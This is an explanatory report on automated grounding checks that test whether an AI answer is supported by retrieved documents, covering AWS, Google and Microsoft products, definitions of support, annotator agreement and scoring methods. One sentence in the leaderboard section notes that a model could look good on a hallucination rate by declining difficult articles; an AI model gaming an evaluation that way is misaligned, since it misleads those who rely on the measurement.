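# Grounding checks on AI answers and the limits of what they show

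## What a grounding check does

A grounding check automatically tests whether documents support the answer an AI model has written from them. Companies run these checks on a chatbot's answers before users see them, to block or flag those with invented content. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell a grounding check with their cloud services, and their suggested uses include customer support, banking and medical summaries.

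### Why answers drawn from documents need checking

By default, a language model answers from what it learned in training. Microsoft explains in *Groundedness detection*, the guide to its own check, that this leaves out private data and anything newer than the training data. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique that Patrick Lewis, Ethan Perez and colleagues named in a 2020 paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. When a user asks a question, a search program looks through a collection of documents for passages that seem relevant. Software then adds those passages, known as the context, to the model's input alongside the question. The model writes its answer as it would any other text, one word or part of a word at a time.

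Nothing in that last step confines the model to the context. It can fill a gap in the passages with material from its training data or with something that is only plausible. It can also mix up the passages. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gave this as a reason for offering a check, writing in *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024) that models "can conflate multiple pieces of information" and so produce something wrong or new. Engineers call both faults hallucination.

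Better instructions and better search reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers from the software company Vectara and three universities, reports that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the context they are given. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports tests of small models that can run on the user's own device. The models were given the correct passages, which ruled out search errors. One of them, Gemma 3n, still had a hallucination rate between 6.26% and 6.72%, depending on the prompt. The newer Gemma 4's rate was more than three percentage points lower. Rewording the prompt changed either model's rate by at most about a quarter of that difference. These are best-case figures, since live search adds errors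 of its own.

The answers therefore have to be checked, and a service that answers thousands of questions a day needs another program to check them.

### What goes in and what comes out

A typical grounding check takes the context, the question and the answer as inputs. It returns a score (usually between 0 and 1), a plain verdict, or the answer with its unsupported passages marked. If it returns a score, the operator picks a threshold, and an answer that scores below it fails.

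*LatentAudit* (2026) uses the simplest form of grounding check as a baseline. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the question, the retrieved evidence and the candidate answer, and asked whether the evidence fully supported the answer. GPT-4o had to reply "supported" or "unsupported". Commercial products often use models trained for this task, but the basic procedure is the same.

A grounding check compares an answer with a set of passages, not with the facts of the world, so the same sentence can be supported by one set and ungrounded against another. An answer is ungrounded if it contains at least one claim (a separately checkable statement) that the passages contradict or do not support. *LatentAudit* used this to build a stress test. It took 400 faithful examples from each dataset and made ungrounded variants by altering the evidence. In one variant the evidence contradicted the answer, in another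 it was replaced with passages on a similar topic from the wrong source, and in a third only weak or incomplete evidence remained, so the answer still read well but was no longer fully supported.

### Amazon Bedrock's check

Companies use the AWS service Bedrock to run AI models from various makers, and Guardrails is Bedrock's set of safety filters. AWS added the "contextual grounding check" to Guardrails in July 2024. When a company uses Bedrock's own retrieval service, the check compares the answer with the passages that the search returns.

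The check returns two scores. The grounding score measures whether the answer agrees with the documents given as context and whether it adds anything to them. The relevance score measures whether the answer addresses the question. AWS's current guide, *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, illustrates the difference with a user who asks for the capital of Japan and a context of two sentences: "London is the capital of UK. Tokyo is the capital of Japan."

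| Answer | Grounding | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Japan is Tokyo. | High | High |
| The capital of Japan is London. | Low | High |
| The capital of UK is London. | High | Low |
| It is raining outside. | Low | Low |

The third answer is true and comes straight from the documents, but it doesn't help the person who asked. It would still pass a check based only on a grounding score.

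Failures in real use are rarely as obvious as the London, Japan example. A second AWS example is closer to what would worry a bank. The context is a short list of fees, including a 23.99% charge for paying a credit card bill late. A customer asks about the transaction charge on a credit card, which is not on the list, and the model answers that it is 23.99%. The number is in the documents, but the model has attached it to the wrong fee. In AWS's demonstration, this answer scored below the grounding threshold of 0.85, and the guardrail blocked it.

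Customers set a threshold for each score, anywhere from 0 to 0.99. AWS does not allow a threshold of 1, because it would block everything, which implies that even a perfectly faithful answer never scores a full 1. With both thresholds at 0.7, an answer that scores below 0.7 on either count fails. There is no standard setting. The 2024 demonstration paired 0.85 for grounding with 0.5 for relevance, while the current guide suggests 0.7 for both as a starting point in some conversational uses. AWS advises that a finance application facing customers may need a high threshold, and otherwise tells customers to test on their own data. (Bedrock also comes in a strict and a more lenient version, which can score the same answer differently.)

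When an answer fails the check, Bedrock can replace it with a message the customer has written in advance. It can also let the answer through and only report the failure, which suits a company that wants to see how the check performs before letting it block answers.

Bedrock's grounding check accepts up to 100,000 characters of context, 1,000 of question and 5,000 of answer. The answer limit is around 800 words of English, which is enough for a help-desk reply but too little for a detailed report. A long contract or medical file can exceed the context limit.

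If a request includes several source documents, Bedrock evaluates them together, so a high grounding score does not tie the answer to any particular one. Bedrock tests long material for relevance in chunks and counts the whole response as relevant if one chunk is. If the application streams answers as the model writes them, a user may read an entire irrelevant response before the check marks it.

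### The same design elsewhere

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a check that takes an answer and up to 200 reference texts, which Google calls "facts". It measures whether the texts support the answer, but not whether the answer is relevant to the question, because it doesn't receive the question. The check treats each sentence of the answer as one claim and cites the texts that support it. It skips sentences with nothing to verify, such as "Here is what I found." The overall score, from 0 to 1, is roughly the share of claims that the texts support.

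One of Google's examples shows that such a score can hide an error. The reference texts describe the film *Titanic* and name Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio as its stars. The answer reads, "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". The first sentence gets a citation but the second doesn't, because Google counts a partly correct claim as ungrounded. The answer as a whole scores 0.54, so a developer who filtered on the overall score with a cut-off of 0.5 would let the false claim about Brad Pitt reach the user. The developer could catch the error by writing software that acts on missing citations.

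Microsoft's check has a fast mode, which returns only a verdict of grounded or ungrounded, and a reasoning mode, which explains what is wrong with each ungrounded passage. Customers choose between medical and general settings. An optional feature rewrites the answer. For example, if a patient is named Jane in the source but Kevin in the summary, it changes Kevin to Jane.

The security company Palo Alto Networks offers the same basic comparison. Its *Prevent Inaccuracies in LLM Outputs with Contextual Grounding* describes a detector that flags any response containing information that is absent from the context or conflicts with it.

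### Filtering answers and measuring systems

All of these products can act on individual answers at run time, before or just after a user sees them, so speed matters. Google designed its check to respond in under half a second so that a chatbot can call it for every answer without a noticeable delay. Microsoft recommends its fast mode for the same reason.

Researchers and software buyers also use grounding checks to measure how a whole system behaves on average. For its published leaderboard, Vectara asks each model to summarize more than 7,700 articles using only the passage provided, without inferring anything or adding its own knowledge. Vectara's detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The model's published rate is the share of its summaries counted as hallucinations. In late 2025, on a new and harder set of articles, the best rate was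 3.3%, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Several stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were above 10%. Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate but separately reports how often each model answered, because a model could otherwise look good by declining the difficult articles.

Averages from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) reports the share of responses that contain unsupported claims. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which deals with biomedical answers, measures an answer's faithfulness as the share of its claims that follow from the evidence, and its hallucination rate as the share that the evidence contradicts. If an answer has ten claims, and the evidence supports nine and neither supports nor contradicts the tenth, the first method counts the whole response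 as hallucinated, while the second gives it 90% faithfulness and a hallucination rate of zero.

### Two ways to be wrong

A check that sorts answers into passes and failures can make two kinds of mistake.

| | The check passes the answer | The check flags the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The context supports the answer** | Correct pass | False rejection |
| **The answer is ungrounded** | False acceptance | Correct flag |

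The false acceptance rate is the share of ungrounded answers that pass a check, and the false rejection rate is the share of supported answers that it flags. Raising a check's threshold can lower the first rate but never raise it, and can raise the second but never lower it. AWS mainly tells customers that a higher threshold lets less hallucinated content through, though it adds that more responses are blocked. Some of the additional blocked responses will be good answers.

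How much a check's errors matter depends on how the check is used. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are ungrounded, and that a check passes 20 of those and wrongly flags 20 supported answers. It flags 50 answers in total, so it reports the correct ungrounded rate of 5%, because the two kinds of error cancel. As a filter, the same check does badly, because its false acceptance rate is 40% and 20 ungrounded answers reach users.

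Papers differ on which outcome they call "positive". If it means a detected hallucination, a false positive is a good answer that the check flagged. If it means a supported answer, a false positive is a bad answer that the check passed, which is the more dangerous mistake. Products differ in the same way. A high score from Google's check means that the texts support the answer, whereas the main field in Microsoft's output is true when the text is ungrounded, and the accompanying score runs from 0 (no ungrounded content) to 1 (entirely ungrounded). This report therefore converts all figures below to false acceptance rates, for bad answers that passed, and false rejection rates, for good answers that were flagged.

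Vendors' descriptions of how well a check performs are usually easy to convert into false acceptance and false rejection rates. Microsoft said it trained its own model because asking a general language model whether an answer was grounded gave "insufficient recall of ungrounded claims". Recall is the share of faults a test catches, so the problem was too many false acceptances. AWS advertised in 2024 that Guardrails filters over 75% of hallucinated responses in retrieval and summarization work, which means a false acceptance rate below 25%. That figure is hard to judge because the announcement didn't include a false rejection rate, and a check that blocked every answer would filter 100% of hallucinated responses.

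Microsoft has been inconsistent about what a pass is worth. Its guide refers to "guaranteeing that readers obtain accurate and reliable medical information". But at the correction feature's launch, the company stressed that it improves reliability without guaranteeing perfection, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*. Another example in the guide supports the more modest claim. A customer asks for the current interest rate and the chatbot answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", so the feature changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." The new answer matches the source except for the missing date, but the source doesn't show whether 4.5% was still the current rate when the customer asked.

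## What it means for an answer to be supported by documents

An answer can differ from the wording of its source without inventing anything. It can shorten a sentence, add up two figures or supply a first name that most readers know. A grounding check needs a rule for how much such change to allow. These rules differ, so one check can pass an answer that another would flag.

### Three definitions

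Under the strictest definition, the context supports a claim only if it states that claim, in the same or different words. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) call a summary sentence "explicitly supported" if it follows from the document and the document contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in the sentence.

Logical entailment is a wider definition of support. A document D entails a sentence s, written D ⊨ s, if s must be true whenever D is. In one example from Ding and colleagues, a news report says that the city of Eugene won the right to host the 2021 athletics world championships without a bidding process, as Osaka had for 2007. A summary adds that this was not the first time. That remark isn't in the report, but it must be true if the report is.

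*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the widest of the three definitions, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A claim meets the standard if a "generic hearer" would, "with a chosen level of confidence", agree to the sentence "According to the source, ..." with the claim filled in. Suppose the source gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. A hearer would agree to "According to the source, Harrison was 25 when the album came out", so the claim is attributable.

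AIS also requires working out what a reply claims before checking it against the source. A chatbot's reply may be just "he was 25 years old", which nobody can check on its own. Rashkin and colleagues first use the earlier conversation to expand such a reply into a full sentence. If its meaning is still unclear, it fails before anyone consults the source. They hide the source from annotators at this stage because a reader who has seen it may mentally correct a garbled reply. Google's check never receives the question, so it has no conversation to use in expanding a short reply.

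The definition's weak point is that no generic hearer exists. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real readers differ in background and expertise. Whoever applies the definition also chooses the level of confidence.

### Contradicted claims and absent claims

A claim can fail because the context contradicts it or because the context doesn't settle whether it is true. A document that says the New York subway opened in 1904 contradicts the claim that it opened in 1910, but neither confirms nor refutes the claim that it opened in late 1904. The "late 1904" claim is an example from the AIS instructions, which tell annotators to reject it.

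Researchers use several names for this distinction. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test set of model-written summaries, calls contradicted claims "intrinsic" hallucinations and uses "extrinsic" for claims that are neither supported by the passage nor true. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a set of answers to questions about long documents, which uses the labels "Contradicted" and "Not Mentioned". Evaluations often merge the two groups. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), for example, labels everything as either attributable or not.

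The distinction affects how to handle a flagged answer. If the source is right, a contradicted claim is wrong, but an absent claim may be true, and another document may confirm it. Ding and colleagues therefore divide absent claims into "out-dependent" claims, which follow from the document together with outside knowledge, and "fabricated" claims, which don't follow even then. Of the 2,044 sentences they labelled from summaries by various models, about 12% were fabricated, 9% were out-dependent and about 3% contradicted the document. A measure that counts only contradictions, like MedRAGChecker's hallucination rate, would miss most of the unsupported sentences in a set like this.

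### Six test cases

Suppose a health insurer's chatbot has two passages to work from. One is from the policy: "The policy covers hospital treatment up to £49,800 a year and dental treatment up to £1,200 a year. It covers physiotherapy if a doctor has referred the patient. The insurer's head office is in Lyon." The other is from the policy's glossary: "Physiotherapy includes hydrotherapy."

| Claim in the answer | Stated | Entailed | "According to the policy, ..." |
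|---|---|---|---|
| **Paraphrase:** The policy pays for hospital care costing up to £49,800 a year. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Rounded number:** The hospital limit is £50,000 a year. | No | No | Depends on the reader |
| **Arithmetic:** The hospital and dental limits add up to £51,000 a year. | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Background knowledge:** The insurer's head office is in France. | No | No | Depends on the reader |
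| **Dropped qualifier:** The policy covers physiotherapy. | No | No | No |
| **Joined passages:** The policy covers hydrotherapy if a doctor has referred the patient. | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the paraphrase and the dropped qualifier get the same verdict under all three definitions.

The rounded number is fair for a customer comparing policies but false for one with a bill of £49,950. People can disagree even when the rounding is hedged. Bao and colleagues give an example of a questionable claim in which a summary says a train was "almost 3 hours" late when it was 2 hours 45 minutes late.

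Even simple arithmetic on figures from a source often relies on other assumptions. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions, though the source specifies this only for the first.

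How much background knowledge is "common" depends on the reader. In an article that Ding and colleagues used, Jack Nicklaus collects his sixth green jacket, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would read this as a paraphrase because Masters winners receive a green jacket, but other readers would see a claim about a tournament that the quoted passage never mentions.

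The dropped qualifier is the most dangerous of the six, because nearly all of the answer's words appear in the source. Someone could defend the answer by reading "covers physiotherapy" as "covers some physiotherapy", which the policy does entail. The AIS instructions rule out this defence because they exclude any output that is misleadingly worded or leaves out important context.

The hydrotherapy claim is supported only because the glossary belongs to the same policy. If the search had returned another insurer's glossary, the chatbot could have written the same sentence, but the documents would not have supported it. Bao and colleagues show a cruder failure of this kind, in which a summary gives koi the weight of goldfish. The source says goldfish weigh 1 pound and grow to 30 cm, while koi weigh up to 2 pounds and reach 2 metres.

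### What the products count as support

Amazon Bedrock's grounding check offers two of these standards, as a Classic tier and a Standard tier. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes Classic as "Strict grounding only". In Classic, anything the source doesn't state lowers the grounding score, and AWS says this includes reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. Standard accommodates answers that contain reasoning, and it scores differently worded answers with the same meaning more consistently. The £51,000 total should therefore score lower in Classic than in Standard. Whether it fails in either tier depends on the customer's threshold.

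A company can end up with a guardrail tier it didn't choose. Classic is the default, and a Standard guardrail reverts to Classic if a developer updates it through the programming interface without specifying the tier. Standard is available only in some of Amazon's data-centre regions, and customers who use it must allow AWS to process requests in more than one region. AWS advises customers who change tiers to test their thresholds again.

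Google Cloud requires the reference texts to "wholly" entail a claim, but its examples are less strict. In one, a reference text says that the *Titanic* carried "over 1,500 people to their death", and the answer says that the sinking led to the death of 1500 people. The claim gets a citation and the answer scores 0.95, compared with 0.99 for answers that stay closer to the texts. Most readers would agree with that verdict, but the answer omits the word "over", and the same omission in describing a savings account's minimum deposit could mislead a customer.

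### How far trained people agree

Researchers test a grounding check by comparing its verdicts with those of human annotators, so it matters how often the annotators agree with each other. For AIS, Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, who had to justify every rating in writing during a pilot. Five of them judged each example, and the majority rating was used. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the source supported an output 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the task.

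Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who guess will often match. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. The AIS annotators scored between 0.69 and 0.79. They agreed less with two of the paper's authors, who rated a small sample as experts (0.54 on one task and 0.61 on another). Most disagreements involved vague wording, which the experts tended to judge more strictly. In one case, the annotators accepted an answer that said "john mayer" when the source discussed "mayer", but the experts did not.

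Bao and colleagues deliberately chose hard material for FaithBench: summaries on which popular automatic detectors disagreed. Their 11 annotators were graduate students and machine learning engineers, and half had published research on hallucination. They marked each suspect stretch of text as one of the following:

| Label | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Questionable:** people may disagree on whether it is a hallucination | Last August | The August of last year |
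| **Benign:** a hallucination, but one that knowledge or reasoning supports and a reader would accept | President Biden visited Japan today | Joe Biden was in Japan today |
| **Unwanted, intrinsic:** the source contradicts it | I ate the pizza | I tossed away the pizza |
| **Unwanted, extrinsic:** neither supported nor true | I ordered a pizza from downstairs | The pizza is yummy |

At least two people annotated every summary, first alone and then after discussing their differences, though they did not have to agree. Each annotator's label for a summary was the worst label they had given any part of it. In the first round, agreement, measured by alpha, was as low as 0 on some of the material. After discussion, alpha reached 0.748 for distinguishing consistent summaries from unwanted ones. It was 0.679 when the researchers counted benign summaries as consistent, and 0.58 when they added questionable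 summaries as a separate class. They acknowledge that agreement on the two intermediate labels, benign and questionable, is low.

The evidence in TRIVIA+ is hard to find because the contexts are long, averaging 9,300 characters and running to 94,000. After Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators over two rounds and audited their work, an individual annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

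The researchers therefore collected several votes on each sentence. In the first round, two people judged each sentence. If they disagreed, two more people judged it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. The researchers then used a statistical model of annotator error to identify and remove the weakest annotators. Three people labelled each of the remaining items, about two thirds of the data. On items with three independent votes, agreement was 0.46 by Fleiss' kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

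In TRIVIA+, an answer gets the label of its worst sentence. In one example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg gives the right dates and calls the battle a turning point, but adds that it caused over 50,000 casualties. That number isn't in the context, so the whole answer counts as unfaithful.

### Why vague standards limit what a test can show

If people can't agree on whether a source supports a claim, a test can only measure whether a check matches the label the annotators happened to choose, not whether the check is right.

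Seo and colleagues estimated how common such cases are. They collected 1,749 items from 14 public test sets, after a language model had removed about 42% of the original material because the statements, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", were unclear without their documents. Four language models then judged the items. Where a model disagreed with the official label and its reasoning passed a review by other models, two of the researchers examined the case. Of these 344 cases, 68 were clear mistakes by the model, 117 (6.7% of the whole set) had the wrong official label, and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous.

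These figures limit how high a flawless check can score. A check that judged every clear case correctly would lose 6.7 points to wrong labels. On the ambiguous items, it would match the official label perhaps half the time and lose about 4.5 more points, for a score of about 89%. A check that scored 93% on the same items would have learned the habits of the people who labelled them, including their mistakes.

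The rankings of the checks also change when the labels are corrected. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, came second of nine checks on the original labels and fifth after Seo and colleagues corrected the errors and removed the ambiguous items. Their method probably exaggerates that change, because they looked for bad labels only among those that differed from large language models' answers, so errors that the models shared with the annotators stayed in the data. Other evaluations don't try to correct their labels. *Verify with Caution* (2025), a study of automatic factuality scores, assumes that its human labels are accurate and largely unambiguous, and lists this as a limitation.

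The argument has limits. In the summaries that Ding and colleagues labelled, 61% of sentences were explicitly supported and would pass under any reasonable standard. The chatbot that quoted a late-payment charge as a transaction fee was wrong under every definition. A test with vague labels can still show that one check is right 60% of the time and another 85%, but vague labels make it very hard to show that a check is right 97% of the time, the sort of figure a hospital or bank might ask for.

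### More annotators, narrower rules, graded labels

Adding annotators is the most common remedy, and it works well against carelessness but less well against shared blind spots. Individual TRIVIA+ annotators were right 77% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, two who agreed should have been right at least 92% of the time. They were right 89% of the time, which suggests that they tended to make mistakes on the same sentences. Annotators can also agree because they all apply a lenient standard. Every FaithBench annotator accepted a summary that referred to the "2014" Booker Prize shortlist, although, as Ding and colleagues point out, the source says only that it was the prize's 46th year.

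Narrower guidelines directly address differences in the standard for support. Chen and colleagues let annotators derive a number or draw a conclusion from the article. Annotators could look up general terms on the internet, but not specific events, dates or people. For example, one article gave only Docter's surname and no job title, so an answer that called Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar was labeled "Not Mentioned". If two labels seemed equally good, annotators chose the stricter one.

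Such rules make labels more repeatable, but they are hard to apply consistently. In their worked Gettysburg example, Chen and colleagues mark "the turning point of the Civil War" as supported, although the printed excerpt says only "the war's turning point". Unless the full article names the war, the label depends on the kind of outside knowledge that the rules forbid. Ding and colleagues have a similar problem. They treat knowledge of language as part of the document and knowledge of the world as external, but it isn't obvious which kind "green jacket" falls under. Even a precise rule is only one of several possible choices, so a check that does well under the TRIVIA+ rules, which accept inferences, may do badly for a customer who wants Bedrock's Classic standard.

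Graded labels keep the disagreement visible instead of forcing a yes or no, and they can also be useful in practice. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 sort sentences into their categories, with access to the web pages the annotators had consulted. At the strictest setting, it accepted over 60% of the sentences, and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinated, so people could concentrate on the rest.

People apply the middle labels least reliably, though. One FaithBench summary says the golfer Camilo Villegas tied a record with two holes-in-one. The record in the source was for five holes-in-one among all the players that day, so the claim is wrong. Of four annotators, two called it questionable and one called it benign.

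With graded labels, the operator must also decide which grades should pass, and that decision can greatly change the results. On the hard summaries in FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a hallucination rate of 49% when only unwanted content counted, which put it fourth of ten models. When questionable and benign content also counted, its rate was 84% and it tied for seventh.

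## How the checks produce a score

Whatever standard of support its designers have in mind, a grounding check has to turn a context and an answer into a number or a verdict. Six families of methods do this, and they can give very different results for the same answer. To compare them, suppose that the insurer's chatbot from the previous section has a three-sentence context and writes a three-sentence answer:

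| | Context | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital** | The policy covers hospital treatment up to £49,800 a year. | Your plan pays for hospital care costing up to £49,800 a year. |
| **Dental** | It covers dental treatment up to £1,200 a year. | It covers dental treatment up to £12,000 a year. |
| **Physiotherapy** | It covers physiotherapy if a doctor has referred the patient. | It covers physiotherapy. |

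The hospital sentence is a fair paraphrase. The dental sentence multiplies the limit by ten, and the physiotherapy sentence leaves out the referral, so a good check should flag the answer. The scores below for this example are illustrative and don't come from any product.

### Text similarity

The method that needs the least computation measures how closely each sentence of the answer resembles some passage in the context. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

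Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, used cosine similarity to estimate whether the answers from a team of AI agents rested on the evidence that the agents had gathered. Their formula is:

support = |{s ∈ S : max cos(f(s), f(c)) ≥ τ}| / |S|

Here S is the set of sentences in the answer, f(s) is the vector for a sentence s, and the maximum runs over every passage c in the context. The vertical bars count the members of a set, and τ is a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 0.65. The formula gives the share of answer sentences whose closest passage has a similarity of at least τ. They built their vectors from simple word counts, but the formula also works with vectors from a neural network.

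In the insurance example, the highest similarities might be 0.88 for the hospital sentence, 0.97 for the dental one and 0.84 for the physiotherapy one. All three exceed 0.65, so the answer gets a perfect score of 1. The false dental sentence scores higher than the accurate hospital sentence because it copies its source except for an extra zero, while the hospital sentence changes several words.

Adding "not" to a long sentence can reverse its meaning but barely change the vector that represents it, because one short word contributes little to that vector. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) took a sentence of more than forty words which states that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave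 0.98. The reversed sentence was closer to the original than the harmless rewording.

Numbers cause similar problems. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with a right and a wrong answer that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other gave 5%. A model passed if its vector for the question was closer to the right answer's vector than to the wrong one's. The models passed 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. On four-digit whole numbers they did no better than guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) suggests a likely reason. In 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers depended more on how alike they looked in writing than on how close they were in value, so £1,200 and £12,000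 would be treated as similar.

A similarity score therefore estimates whether the answer stays on the subject of the context. It largely discards negations, amounts and conditions, so it catches answers about a different subject but misses errors in answers that stay on topic. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) reports this pattern for a suspicion score that combined cosine similarity, an entailment score and a word-level comparison. The score averaged 0.11 for faithful answers and 0.49 for answers swapped in from other questions, with no overlap between the two groups. When ChatGPT had written the false answers, the score averaged 0.30 for faithful answers and 0.33 for false ones. Sinha examined 30 of these ChatGPT errors and classed 87% as subtle rewordings or plausible inferences.

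Embeddings remain useful for search and as a cheap first screen. Li and colleagues paired theirs with a judge model, which they ran on only a few answers because of its cost. Kersting and colleagues tried to improve embedding checks by comparing the change in embedding from one sentence to the next with the changes at similar points in a large body of text. On a small set of human-labelled answers, their score ranked an ungrounded answer as more suspicious than a supported one 56% of the time, compared with 69% for plain cosine similarity.

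### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier learns from pairs of sentences that people have labelled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For a new pair, it returns a probability for each label. Some training pairs share most of their words but contradict each other, so the classifier can learn to respond to a "not" or a changed figure.

The training pairs are mostly single sentences, but a real context may run to many pages. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) gave a classifier a whole document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence the document did not support. The classifier put the probability that the document entailed the summary at 0.91. When they had it score each document sentence against each summary sentence instead, the unsupported sentence scored no higher than 0.04.

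Their method turns that grid of pair scores into one number by keeping the best score for each sentence of the answer and then taking the mean. For the insurance answer, the grid might look like this:

| Context sentence | Hospital claim | Dental claim | Physiotherapy claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital** | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| **Dental** | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| **Physiotherapy** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
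| **Best score** | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The mean of the best scores is 0.62, so an operator with a threshold of 0.5 would let the answer through even though the classifier caught the dental error. The classifier gave the physiotherapy claim 0.80, which is an easy mistake to make because nothing in the source openly conflicts with that claim.

The longer the answer, the less one low-scoring sentence lowers the average. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the mean is still 0.89. Sinha used the lowest sentence score instead, which would give the insurance answer 0.10. But under this method, a single mistaken low score fails the whole answer. If a classifier wrongly gave low scores to 2% of supported sentences, at random, about a third of faithful twenty-sentence answers would fail.

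A check that keeps only the best passage for each sentence will fail a claim that depends on two passages, like the hydrotherapy claim in the previous section. Splitting the text also separates sentences from their context, so the "it" in "It covers physiotherapy" no longer refers to anything.

Later methods changed each of these steps. A second version of SummaC replaced the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the full distribution of each sentence's scores, sorted into 50 bins, so one unusually high score matters less. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes AlignScore, a 2023 method that splits the context into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), which keeps neighbouring facts together. AlignScore was trained on data from seven language tasks, including entailment, paraphrase and fact verification. It still keeps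 the best chunk's score for each sentence and averages the results, so it can't combine facts from distant chunks.

Vectara's detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), can score a whole summary against a whole article in one pass. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that HHEM's open version is small, with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that later versions accept longer contexts than the original. HHEM needs no fixed rule for combining sentence scores, but it must still weigh sentences against each other, and the final score doesn't show how it does this. Vectara also keeps most details of HHEM's training confidential.

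### Checkers trained on synthetic errors

Human-labelled examples of ungrounded answers are scarce and expensive, so researchers generate artificial ones. Early methods used simple rules, such as negating a sentence in a correct summary, and Laban and colleagues trained the second version of SummaC on 10,000 examples from a collection made this way. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to write more realistic errors and trained small models on them. These examples teach a model to check every fact within a claim and to combine information from several sentences, which sentence-pair methods do badly. The best of these models had 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. A later version, Bespoke-MiniCheck, has seven billion parameters.

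Such a checker estimates whether a claim looks more like the supported or the corrupted examples in its training data. It learns little about errors that the generating model seldom produced. In the insurance example, it might give the hospital claim 0.97 and the dental claim 0.05, since a changed number is an obvious error to generate.

The physiotherapy claim is harder to score. It states one fact, that the policy covers physiotherapy, and the context mentions that fact but attaches a condition. A checker that only looks up the facts in a claim will miss a condition that the claim leaves out. The score might be 0.2 if the checker's training data included claims with dropped conditions and 0.8 if it didn't.

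Unfamiliar material can also cause the opposite mistake, where a checker flags sound answers as faulty. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, gave the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck a set of answers about computer code, half of them faulty. It flagged practically every answer, so it caught all the faulty ones, but only half of the answers it flagged were faulty.

### Splitting an answer into claims

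One sentence can contain several claims, some supported and some not. FActScore (2023) and RAGAS (2024), two evaluation methods, therefore break an answer into short claims and check each one separately. RAGAS reports the result as a fraction:

faithfulness = number of supported claims / number of claims

MedRAGChecker and Google's check report similar fractions. If the model that checks the claims accepts the hospital and physiotherapy claims, the insurance answer scores 2/3, or 0.67. If it detects the missing referral, the answer scores 0.33.

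The fraction gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong drug dose lowers the score by the same amount as a wrong opening time. Padding can also raise the score. Three more true statements about the policy would raise it from 0.33 to 0.67 without making the answer any safer.

Splitting can also change what the answer means, especially where one part of a sentence limits another:

| Sentence in an answer | Claims after a careless split | Result |
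|---|---|---|
| The policy covers physiotherapy if a doctor has referred the patient. | The policy covers physiotherapy. A doctor has referred the patient. | **False rejection:** the context supports the sentence but neither claim |
| If the patient is over 65, the policy covers hospital treatment up to £49,800 a year. | The policy covers hospital treatment up to £49,800 a year. | **False acceptance:** the invented age limit has disappeared |

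Words such as "because", "unless" and "only" create the same problem. A medical record may show that a patient took aspirin and that the patient bled, which supports both halves of "The patient bled because of the aspirin" but not the causal link. The splitting prompt can include an instruction to keep conditions and causes attached to the claims they qualify, but this makes the claims longer and harder to check, which reduces the benefit of splitting.

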